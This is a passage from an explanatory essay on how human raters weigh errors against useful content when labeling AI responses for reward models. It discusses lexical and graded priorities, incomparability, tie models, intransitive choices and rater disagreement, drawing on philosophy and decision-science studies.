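Training on prices moved the model towards getting the more valuable pairs right, but weakened it on style. Random guessing would get 50 percent of the pairs right, so neither model learned much about the labelers' preferences overall. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on prices ranked 65 percent of all pairs correctly and the other model 50 percent. With a stronger penalty, both ranked only 34 percent correctly. On benchmarks with objective answers, such as TruthfulQA, the two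 models did about equally well.

The gain on substance doesn't give an exchange rate between quality and quantity either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which pairs differed in substance, and its instructions counted both factual accuracy and completeness as substance. It might be possible to estimate the rate from the dataset, but someone would first have to count the errors and useful points in each response.

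### A lexical rater has no price

Nobody in the study paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to support the view that real and hypothetical payments usually give similar answers. If labelers named prices twice as high as they would really pay, for errors and style alike, the rescaling would remove the exaggeration and the exchange rates would stay the same. Uneven exaggeration, however, could distort the rates. Saying that one would pay $20 to avoid a medical error sounds responsible and requires no actual payment, while few people would feel any need to exaggerate the value of a better layout.

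The small number of labelers matters more when the goal is to learn about raters in general. Only one labeler judged each training pair. On a small set that they all judged, the labelers agreed with each other about 67 percent of the time.

A strict priority creates a deeper problem, because Whitfill and Slocum's guarantee assumes that preferences are continuous. If someone prefers C to A and A to B, there has to be some lottery between C and B that they consider exactly as good as A. Let Response C have no errors and 8 useful points. The graded rater who deducts 6 points for an error values C at 8, A at 3 and B at 2. A lottery with a one-in-six chance of C and a five-in-six chance of B is worth

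$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 8 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 2 = 3,$$

so it ties with A.

A lexical rater who looks first at the chance of an error also prefers C to A and A to B. But any chance of getting B makes the lottery worse than A, however small it is, and without that chance the lottery is simply C, which is better than A. No lottery ties with A, so this rater's preferences aren't continuous. (These lotteries are realistic, since a language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt.)

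The guarantee that prices identify the best model therefore doesn't cover a developer who gives accuracy strict priority. The negative result still applies, because a method that fails for some continuous preferences still fails when lexical preferences are also allowed.

A similar problem arises with money. If a labeler would pay $6 to avoid an error and 10 cents for each extra useful point, however many there are, then 61 extra points are worth more to them than avoiding the error. A labeler who gives strict priority to avoiding errors can't have both prices, because they would have to pay any amount to avoid the error or nothing for the extra points.

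But the labeling software requires even a lexical labeler to enter a number. If they enter $20 for the error and 50 cents for a useful point, the reward model learns that 40 points make up for an error, which the labeler doesn't believe. Such labelers might produce a cluster of very high prices, but the published prices have a single peak and few extreme values. This is only weak evidence against the presence of such labelers, because the dataset doesn't identify the pairs in which one response had an error that the labeler noticed. Researchers could find out more by adding a "no amount would be enough" button.

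### Inferring strength from other signals

Developers can also try to infer how strong a preference is without asking for a number. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses a signal that may reflect strength, such as how quickly a rater answered, to rank judgments from strongest to weakest. It compares judgments only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as judgments by one rater, because taking 20 seconds can suggest more hesitation in a fast reader than in a slow one.

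Training then adjusts the scores so that stronger preferences get wider gaps. Suppose that a rater made two judgments, and the first seems stronger. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the gaps between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The method adds a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking, and the probability of this ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

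The probability is about 49 percent with gaps of 2 and 1 but about 22 percent with gaps of 1 and 2, so training favors scores that put the wider gap on the stronger preference. If a group contains only one judgment, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of AI responses. Agreement among the four worked best, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time worked poorly, possibly because it included the time raters spent filling in reasons and other details. It can also mislead when a trade-off involves accuracy, because a rater may need several minutes to find an error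 that then completely decides their preference.

Agreement among raters is useful for training, but it doesn't measure how strong their preferences are. Four raters can agree as fully about a misspelled name as about dangerous advice. Agreement may help mainly because it identifies judgments that are less likely to be mistakes.

Even a perfect ranking by strength couldn't distinguish a strict priority from a sufficiently heavy weight on errors.

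### Training raters to fit the formula

All of these methods are meant to show how raters make trade-offs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead try to get people to choose the way the training formula assumes.

Their participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Under one formula, people add up the points within each path. Under another, they judge how far each path departs from the best possible decisions. The formulas give different predictions when, for example, one path picks up coins but heads away from the goal.

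Showing participants the totals for either formula moved their choices towards that formula. So did teaching them to calculate the totals, in groups of 10. When participants learned a formula on one grid and then judged paths on a different-looking grid with new rewards, adding up points carried over but judging decisions didn't, perhaps because calculating the latter was tiring. Changing only the question had a small effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards adding up points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

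Better conformity mostly led to better reward models, but not always. Participants who had learned to add up points on the original grid made choices that fit that formula more closely, but the reward model trained on those choices did worse than the one trained on untrained participants' choices.

A developer could use similar training to make raters of AI responses deduct 6 points for every error. Their choices would then show a clear exchange rate set by the developer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their values without changing those values. They could check the results against the right answer because they had told everyone what each coin and move was worth. Nobody knows in advance what an error is worth to a rater, so a developer couldn't tell whether the training had helped raters express their own trade-off or replaced it.

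## What if a rater cannot rank two responses?

A rater can understand two responses and still be unable to say which is better. If the interface requires a choice, the rater makes one, and it looks like any other choice in the preference dataset. This rater is easy to mistake for one with a strict priority, because neither has an exchange rate between quality and quantity.

### No exchange rate, but still a ranking

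*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) separates two ideas that philosophers often treat as one. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two items are incomparable if nothing positive can be said about how they rank, such as that one is better or that they are equally good. Incommensurable values don't make items incomparable, because people can rank things without a unit, as they do in a list of priorities.

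A lexical rater has no common unit for errors and useful points but can still rank any two responses unless they match on both.

People also say that two things "can't be compared" when they mean that one matters far more. Many would say this about friendship and money, but Chang points out that incomparability is symmetrical, while these people put friendship above money. She calls such cases "emphatic comparability". A rater who writes that a dangerous dosage error can't be compared with a few extra tips has probably already ranked the two responses.

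Sometimes a rater cannot rank two responses because of the question. Chang argues that one thing is only ever better than another in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. "Which response is better?" does not specify the respect, and a rater who can't rank two answers about a medicine for overall helpfulness may find it easy to rank them for safety. A question can also fail to apply, such as "Which response quotes its sources more accurately?" when neither response quotes any.

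(The terms vary between authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two items incommensurable whenever neither is better and they aren't equally good.)

### The small-improvement argument

Response A has no errors and 3 useful points, and Response B has one error and 8. A rater who thinks that neither is better might simply consider them equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out:

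1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. Adding one useful point to B gives a new response, B+, with one error and 9 points. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ still isn't better than A.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than A. So A and B aren't equally good.

A graded rater who deducts exactly 5 points for an error doesn't fit this pattern. That rater scores A and B equally but ranks B+ above A because of the extra point.

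The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luce published an earlier version of this argument, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

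A rater might fit the pattern because their exchange rate is a range instead of a number. Suppose a rater is sure that an error outweighs 3 useful points and is outweighed by 8, but can't narrow it down further. B leads A by 5 points and B+ leads by 6, so the rater can't rank either of them against A. The rater would prefer B if it had 12 points, a lead of 9, and would prefer A if B had only 5, a lead of 2.

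### What the missing ranking might mean

Raz took cases like the two careers at face value and concluded that the options are incomparable. If so, there seems to be no good reason to choose either one. A common reply is that people are justified in choosing any option that isn't worse than another, and neither career is worse.

Others think that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. On this view, step 1 or step 3 seems true but is false. The rater with the range might care about an error as much as 7 useful points without having worked this out, in which case A was better all along. Derek Parfit, who defended a similar kind of imprecision, replied that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

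A third view is that "better" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle it. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that B is better than A. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that the argument can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. One advantage of the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that ordinary words have borderline cases.

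Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. A small difference in one respect surely can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo.

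The same argument works for responses. If we remove B's useful points one at a time, we end up with one error and nothing useful, which is clearly worse than A. If no single point can determine whether two responses are comparable, A and B were comparable from the start. But Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet a single grain isn't a heap. This objection seems strong, because the argument needs its claim about single points to hold at every step.

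Ignorance is the most useful explanation to test for training purposes, because a developer can address it by marking errors in the responses, explaining their consequences, or asking a specialist. If the rater can then rank the responses, the problem was missing information. If the rater still cannot, a record of choices is unlikely to show whether the cause was vagueness, parity or incomparability, and a reward model would have to handle all three in much the same way.

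### Letting people avoid a choice

Economists have tested whether people fail to rank options by letting them avoid the choice. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered 55 participants 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the participant's color paid €15. Urn B had the same unknown mix throughout, while the known mix in Urn A changed by five balls from one choice to the next. Participants could also say they were indifferent, and a random device would then choose for them.

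This works much like a series of small improvements. If a participant is truly indifferent at one mix, five more winning balls should make Urn A better, so nobody who can rank the urns should use the random device more than once. Yet 48 percent of the participants used it at least twice. (This figure leaves out 20 people who made plainly bad choices at the extremes, but including them gave similar results.)

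Participants might just have been careless or ignored small differences. In a second experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50, which should leave both habits unchanged. This time, 90 percent used the random device at most once.

Some people may also like to randomize. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reports a further experiment on participants who showed the pattern. About half behaved as if they couldn't rank the urns, about a third as if they preferred randomizing, and the rest fit both descriptions. Willingness to pay helped to separate the groups, because only someone who wants a random choice has a reason to pay a little for it.

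These results are good evidence that people can fail to rank options, but the participants failed because they lacked information about an urn. They were more like a rater who can't check a claim than one who knows the claim is false but can't weigh it against five useful points.

A choice between headphones comes closer to a conflict between attributes. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) used five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. Some had to choose every time, while others could say "I'm not choosing now". If that menu counted and they won a headset, not choosing cost them £1 in one experiment and 50 pence in another.

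About 35 percent of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the menus. One participant preferred each of two headsets to the same two alternatives but deferred when asked to choose between the favorites. In the first experiment, people could try the headsets before making a final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more. But people deferred about as often in the second, where they learned nothing new by waiting.

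People who could defer were also more consistent when they did choose. Across both experiments, 71 percent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 percent of those forced to choose. Some of this gap is expected, because people who choose less often have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would also have avoided contradiction, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4. Neither experiment showed a statistically significant difference on its own.

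Among participants who scored as most indecisive on a personality questionnaire, 78 percent were fully consistent when they could defer and only 47 percent when they couldn't. Among the most decisive, the figures were 72 and 70 percent. Forcing a choice therefore seems to reduce consistency mainly among people who have trouble choosing.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer that used small improvements more directly. Participants could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or postpone the choice for a week without the bonus. Some people postponed, though anyone who considered the lottery and the cash equally good should have committed to one and taken the bonus.

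### Ties, bad pairs and abstentions

A rating interface can offer similar ways out, but the labels it offers determine which problems a developer can later tell apart.

| The rater's view | Forced choice | With a tie option | With "both bad" and "cannot judge" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | A or B | Tie | Tie |
| Understands both but can't rank them | A or B | Probably tie | Tie or cannot judge |
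| Both poor, A slightly less so | A | A | A or both bad |
| Doesn't know the subject | A or B | Probably tie | Cannot judge |

Unlike the other labels, "both bad" records an absolute judgment of the two responses rather than a comparison. A rater can dislike both and still know which is worse, so a developer would lose less information by asking for the ranking first and asking separately whether either response is acceptable.

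"Cannot judge" also has more than one meaning. Gerasimou (2018), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, gives three reasons people put off a choice: they can't decide between the options, find them all unattractive, or have too much to consider. With AI responses, a rater may also lack the knowledge to check a claim. "I don't know enough to judge" and "I understand both but can't rank them" would work better as separate labels, because more information may help only with the first.

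Raters who abstain must lose something, or at least earn nothing for it, because a rater who earns the same for skipping a pair as for judging it has a good reason to skip the long ones. Even with a fee for deferring, 8 of the 154 headset participants who could defer did so on all or almost all of the menus.

### What a tie does to the scores

In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson published an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that adds an outcome for ties. Give each response a strength $s$, which is $e$ raised to the power of its score. The probabilities are then

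$$P(A) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B + \nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}{s_A + s_B + \nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}},$$

and the probability of choosing B has $s_B$ on top. The tie parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are. If it is 0, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose both strengths are 1 and $\nu$ is 1. Each of the three terms is then 1, so the rater is equally likely to pick A, pick B or declare a tie. If A's strength rises to 9, the terms become 9, 1 and 3. The rater then picks A 69 percent of the time, declares a tie 23 percent of the time and picks B 8 percent of the time.

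Ties are most likely when the two responses have equal scores and become rarer as the gap between the scores grows. Training on a tie therefore pulls the scores together. This makes sense if the rater meant that the responses were equally good, but not if the rater couldn't rank them.

Suppose the rater who thinks an error offsets between 3 and 8 useful points reports a tie whenever they can't rank two responses. They report a tie between A and each of three versions of B, with 8, 9 and 10 useful points. If these were real ties, they would imply that an error offsets 5, 6 and 7 points respectively. A model with one exchange rate would have to use a value like 6, even though the rater never gave that figure.

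The scores can't fit all of this rater's answers either. The rater always prefers the version of B with more points, so suppose the model gives the three versions scores of 1, 2 and 3. Wherever the model puts A, it is at least 1 away from the lowest or the highest version, and the rater always calls that pair a tie. Neighboring versions are also 1 apart, but the rater never calls them a tie. At any given gap, the probabilities of a tie and of a preference can't add up to more than 100 percent, so the model has to get some of these answers wrong. Changing $\nu$ or spacing the versions unevenly doesn't help.

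A developer might try giving each response a range of scores and treating overlapping ranges as unranked. For this rater, A scores 3, B scores anywhere from 0 to 5, and B+ from 1 to 6. These ranges overlap, so this method also fails to rank B+ above B, although B+ is better however heavily the rater penalizes errors. Keeping a range of exchange rates and ranking a pair only when the order is the same at every rate would avoid that mistake. But this may not capture parity, since Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that no representation of value by intervals can.

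### What a forced label adds

If the same rater has to choose, their recorded preference depends on how they break the deadlock. They might favor accuracy, since people often fall back on the attribute they consider more important. They would then keep picking A until B's lead reached 8 useful points, and a reward model would learn that one error offsets 8 useful points. If they favored the longer response instead, they would switch to B at a lead of 3. The two datasets would imply very different exchange rates, even though the rater viewed errors and useful points the same way in both cases.

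A rater who instead picks at random, with equal odds, adds noise. Over many repeats, the even split would lead the model to score the two responses equally, just as a tie would. With only one judgment per pair, the model would raise the score of whichever response the rater happened to pick. The rater also has a one in four chance of picking both B over A and A over B+. Those two choices and the rater's real preference for B+ over B form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

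A developer could look for such pairs with a small-improvement check:

1. Select pairs on which raters reported a tie, abstained or disagreed with themselves.
2. Add one clearly useful point to B and confirm that the rater prefers B+ to B.
3. Ask the same rater to compare A with B+.
4. Repeat the check with an improved version of A against the original B.

If the rater considered A and B equal, each improved response should win. If neither does, the pair probably isn't a real tie. Step 4 is needed because a rater who slightly prefers A might still not choose B+, but should choose an improved A.

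When raters must choose one response, the check needs repeated judgments. If A and B have equal scores, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that B+ should beat A as often as it beats B. If B+ beat B 95 percent of the time but beat A only 55 percent of the time, that would be a warning sign, though not proof. B+ is almost the same text as B, so its extra point is easy to see, but A is a different text. Some of the gap could therefore come from the difficulty of comparing unlike responses, even for a rater who values A and B equally.

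Before discarding a flagged pair, developers could ask the rater a narrower question, such as which response is safer to act on, or send the pair to someone who knows the subject. If that person can't rank the responses either, leaving the pair out of reward-model training does less harm than recording a winner or a tie.

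## What do inconsistent judgments reveal?

Preference datasets contain three kinds of inconsistency. A rater may change their answer when they see the same pair again. A rater may also prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which forms a cycle. Different raters may disagree about the same pair. Each trade-off rule predicts a different pattern of inconsistency, so the inconsistency isn't necessarily noise.

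| Rule | When a rater is most likely to change an answer | Cycles | Why two raters with this rule disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical, quality first | They notice an error on one occasion and miss it on the other | None | One of them misses an error, or they want different amounts of detail |
| Graded, fixed cost per error | The two responses have nearly equal scores | None | Their exchange rates differ |
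| Threshold, quality first | The difference in errors is close to the threshold | Possible, in one direction only | Their thresholds differ |

The third column leaves out slips because they can produce a cycle under any rule. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in labeled data, similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

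### When a rater changes an answer

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeat their judgments of AI responses. Its 87 participants judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

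| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Choosing between the two responses at random would match a participant's earlier choice about half the time, so the slight preferences were not much more stable than coin flips. Some of the other 24 answers may not be reversals, because participants could also say that the responses were about the same. With only ten participants, the gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance.

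Raters who follow a graded rule should waver most when two responses are nearly equal, so the pattern of inconsistent judgments fits such a rule. But nobody counted the errors or useful points in these responses, so it isn't clear which considerations the participants were wavering between.

Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers kept only the 291 strong-preference pairs for their reward model. This makes the labels more reliable, but it discards the pairs that are most informative about an exchange rate. Suppose a graded rater deducts 5 points for an error, and a developer keeps only the pairs that this rater would score at least 3 points apart. Among the remaining pairs that differ by one error, the rater picks the error-free response when the longer one leads by up to 2 useful points, and the longer one when it leads by 8 or more. Any deduction between 2 and 8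 points fits those choices.

A changed answer can also mean that the rater had no preference to begin with. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before they ask how to combine raters' answers. They found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and they sorted these cases into four kinds.

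| Kind of answer | What it reflects | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A flaw in the task, or a rater who misread it | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps a weakly formed one | 1 |

One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a non-attitude. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, which the researchers count as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

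These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in general, because every case was already inconsistent. The sorting also relies on the researchers' view of which content could support a real preference. The data are ratings of single responses, not choices between two. Someone who scores two responses 80 and 60 on Monday and 50 and 30 on Friday has lowered both scores by 30 points but would choose the same response on both days.

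Constructed preferences, which raters form as they judge, can resemble a lexical rule whose order keeps changing. A rater who happens to notice a wrong date may choose based on accuracy, but on another day the same rater may choose a response because it covers more.

### How a threshold produces a cycle

Threshold priority can lead to a cycle even if the rater never makes a mistake. Take three responses to the same prompt.

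| Response | Errors | Useful points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 7 |

The rater lets errors decide only if the responses differ by two or more, and otherwise picks the one with more useful points.

1. A and B differ by one error, which doesn't count, so B wins by 5 points to 3.
2. B and C also differ by one error, so C wins by 7 points to 5.
3. A and C differ by two errors, so A wins.

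When people prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. A reward model has to get at least one of them wrong, because B's score would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's.

The other rules rank the responses consistently. A lexical rater who puts quality first ranks them A, B, C. A graded rater who deducts $c$ points per error scores them $3$, $5-c$ and $7-2c$, so C comes first if $c$ is below 2 and A if it is above 2.

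If $c$ is exactly 2, all three responses score 3 and the rater might choose at random. Two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles, so a cycle would appear a quarter of the time. But random cycles run in both directions equally often, while the threshold rule produces cycles only in the direction shown above. Repeated cycles in that direction are therefore hard to explain as chance.

Cycles don't prove that the rater has a threshold. Tversky showed that a graded rule can also produce them if the rater compares the options one attribute at a time. Suppose a rater feels that one extra error cancels out 1 useful point but that two cancel out 5. The rater picks B over A and C over B, because each 2-point lead outweighs one error, but picks A over C, because a 4-point lead doesn't outweigh two errors. A researcher could tell this rater from one with a threshold by giving C 9 useful points.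 The graded rater would then pick C over A, because a 6-point lead outweighs two errors, but the threshold rater would still pick A.

A fixed penalty per error avoids the problem because two errors then count twice as much as one. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, raters who add up differences across attributes are guaranteed to avoid cycles only if the value they give each difference is proportional to its size. With two attributes, the values may follow a curve, but the curve must be the same for both, apart from a change of units.

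### Do people really choose in cycles?

To find out, Tversky designed options around the threshold rule. His first experiment used five gambles. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose slightly (from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 overall) and the prize fell slightly (from $5.00 to $4.00 overall). Participants saw the chance as a shaded part of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between adjacent gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

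He tested 18 Harvard students and invited back the 8 who had chosen in this way. Each then judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. The first participant took the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighboring gambles, but in only 15 percent of those between the first gamble and the last. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices. When interviewed, one of them described the threshold rule almost exactly but didn't think it would lead to cycles.

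The second experiment was closer to a rater's task. Students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability was the most important but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He again kept only the students whose early choices fit the threshold rule, 15 out of 36, and spaced the new applicants to match each student's apparent threshold. About 31 percent of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle. The expected rate was 20 percent for people with consistent rankings who sometimes slip and 30 percent for people using the threshold rule. None of the students had noticed their cycles. One thought he must have made a mistake, but when the threshold rule was explained to him, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

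Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that people can appear to choose in cycles when their preferences merely change over time. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. From nearest to farthest, the possible meeting places rank ABC on the first day, BCA on the second and CAB on the third. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking is consistent on any given day.

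A rater whose attention moves from accuracy to layout to tone could produce the same pattern. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a test that allows rankings to change. If a person always has some ranking, then for any three options

$$P(B \succ A) + P(C \succ B) - P(C \succ A) \le 1.$$

Whenever the person ranks B above A and C above B, they must also rank C above A. If each of the first two rankings holds 90 percent of the time, both hold at least 80 percent of the time, so C must beat A at least that often. In general, the sum of the first two probabilities minus the third can't exceed 1. The professor's choices stay within this limit. A rater who follows the threshold rule above but slips 5 percent of the time far exceeds it, at $0.95 + 0.95 - 0.05 = 1.85$.

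Only one of Tversky's eight participants failed this test by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 students they hadn't preselected, using three sets of gambles. One student failed significantly on two sets and nobody else did on any, which makes two failures in 54 tests, about as many as chance alone would produce.

This is a good reason not to treat Tversky's results as proof of cyclical preferences. But a person can pass the test and still have cyclical preferences some of the time. Someone who used the threshold rule a third of the time and otherwise ranked the three responses at random would reach exactly 1 and pass.

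Later analyses find more evidence of real cycles. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed Tversky's gamble data and four replications. They fitted a threshold rule and a graded rule, each of which can produce cycles. Among the participants for whom they could make a prediction, two thirds were best described by a form of one of these rules that produces cycles. The graded rule fit significantly better than the threshold rule for about 20 percent of all participants. The paper also cites earlier analyses of the replications that found strong evidence against shifting rankings for about a quarter of participants.

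Some of these studies preselected people who seemed likely to choose in cycles, so the shares don't show how common cycles are. Birnbaum found that very few people chose in the cycles that the priority heuristic predicts. Some people probably have cyclical preferences when a researcher designs the options to produce them. But a graded rule explains many of these cycles at least as well as a threshold does, so a cycle is only weak evidence that a rater has a threshold.

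None of these experiments used AI responses. The closest data come from search results. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers which of two web documents was more relevant to a query. They tested every pair among 12 documents for each of 12 queries, with and without a tie option, and checked every set of three documents for contradictions.

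| Sets of three documents | Free of contradictions |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 96% |
| Ties allowed, all sets | 75% |
| Ties allowed, no ties in the set | 98% |
| Ties allowed, one tie | 90% |
| Ties allowed, two or more ties | 32% |

Random choices would be consistent 75 percent of the time in the forced-choice version, so 96 percent is high. In the version that allowed ties, most of the contradictions involved ties. This is expected if judges notice only differences above some threshold, because A and B can seem equally relevant, and so can B and C, while the difference between A and C is large enough to notice.

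But Hui and Berberich combined the answers of at least three workers on each pair, and different workers usually judged the different pairs in a set, so their figures describe the workers as a group rather than any individual. They cite an earlier study in which six trained judges each compared all the documents for a query, and 99 percent of the sets had no contradictions. In both studies, people judged a single attribute, relevance, so cycles of Tversky's kind had little chance to appear.

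### When raters disagree with each other

If 60 percent of raters pick A and 40 percent pick B, every rater may be wavering, with a 60 percent chance of picking A each time, or there may be two groups with firm and opposite preferences. Showing everyone the pair again distinguishes these cases, because wavering raters would repeat their choice only 52 percent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while raters with firm preferences would nearly always repeat it.

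*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the disagreement in two large datasets seems to reflect differences in what people want. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of responses, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses separately. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences. On 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Those disagreements are unlikely to come from raters wavering between two nearly equal responses.

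Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, in four groups: unclear prompts, response style, refusals and errors. The ten categories were the most common causes that applied to both datasets, and a pair of responses could fall into several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
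| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53. People want different amounts of detail in answer to a question like this, so two raters who both put accuracy strictly first can still disagree about the pair, because neither response has an error. For a rater who wants a short answer, extra material makes a response worse, so that rater faces no trade-off when the shorter response is also more accurate.

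Zhang and colleagues note that raters can disagree about errors either because the errors are hard to detect or because raters differ over how much they matter. The raters have different priorities or exchange rates only in the second case. Showing a rater the same pair again may not distinguish the two cases, because a rater who doesn't know that a claim is false will probably miss the error again.

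The percentages are rough because they depend on how the researchers read the examples. When three of the researchers sorted the same examples, their agreement was moderate (0.68 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect). But the prominence of detail and format is fairly good evidence that raters often disagree without anyone making a mistake.

Some disagreements come from the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes "better" to mean "more thorough" will favor quantity every time, so a consistency check won't catch the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, but not the kind that comes from a real difference in priorities.

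Combining the choices of raters who disagree can also create a cycle that doesn't appear in any one rater's choices. Suppose three lexical raters compare responses X, Y and Z. One puts accuracy first, another coverage, and the third clarity.

| First priority | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | X, Y, Z |
| Coverage | Y, Z, X |
| Clarity | Z, X, Y |

Three raters who each have strict and consistent priorities can still produce majority labels that form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox (1785). A developer who looked only at the majority labels might wrongly conclude that the raters use thresholds or choose carelessly.

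### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Removing inconsistent raters to improve a dataset can change its majority labels. In PluriHarms, which also uses ratings rather than pairwise choices, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters judged the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the high-inconsistency raters flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of prompts.

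A simulation repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority view. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped the labels of 17 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11, so some labels change whichever half a developer keeps.

Their measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary among different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary in general. It also doesn't involve repeated answers, so someone who considers most privacy questions harmless and a few dangerous would count as inconsistent, even if they would give every prompt the same rating again. The flipped labels are therefore good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show that the removed raters were less reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would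 improve a reward model.

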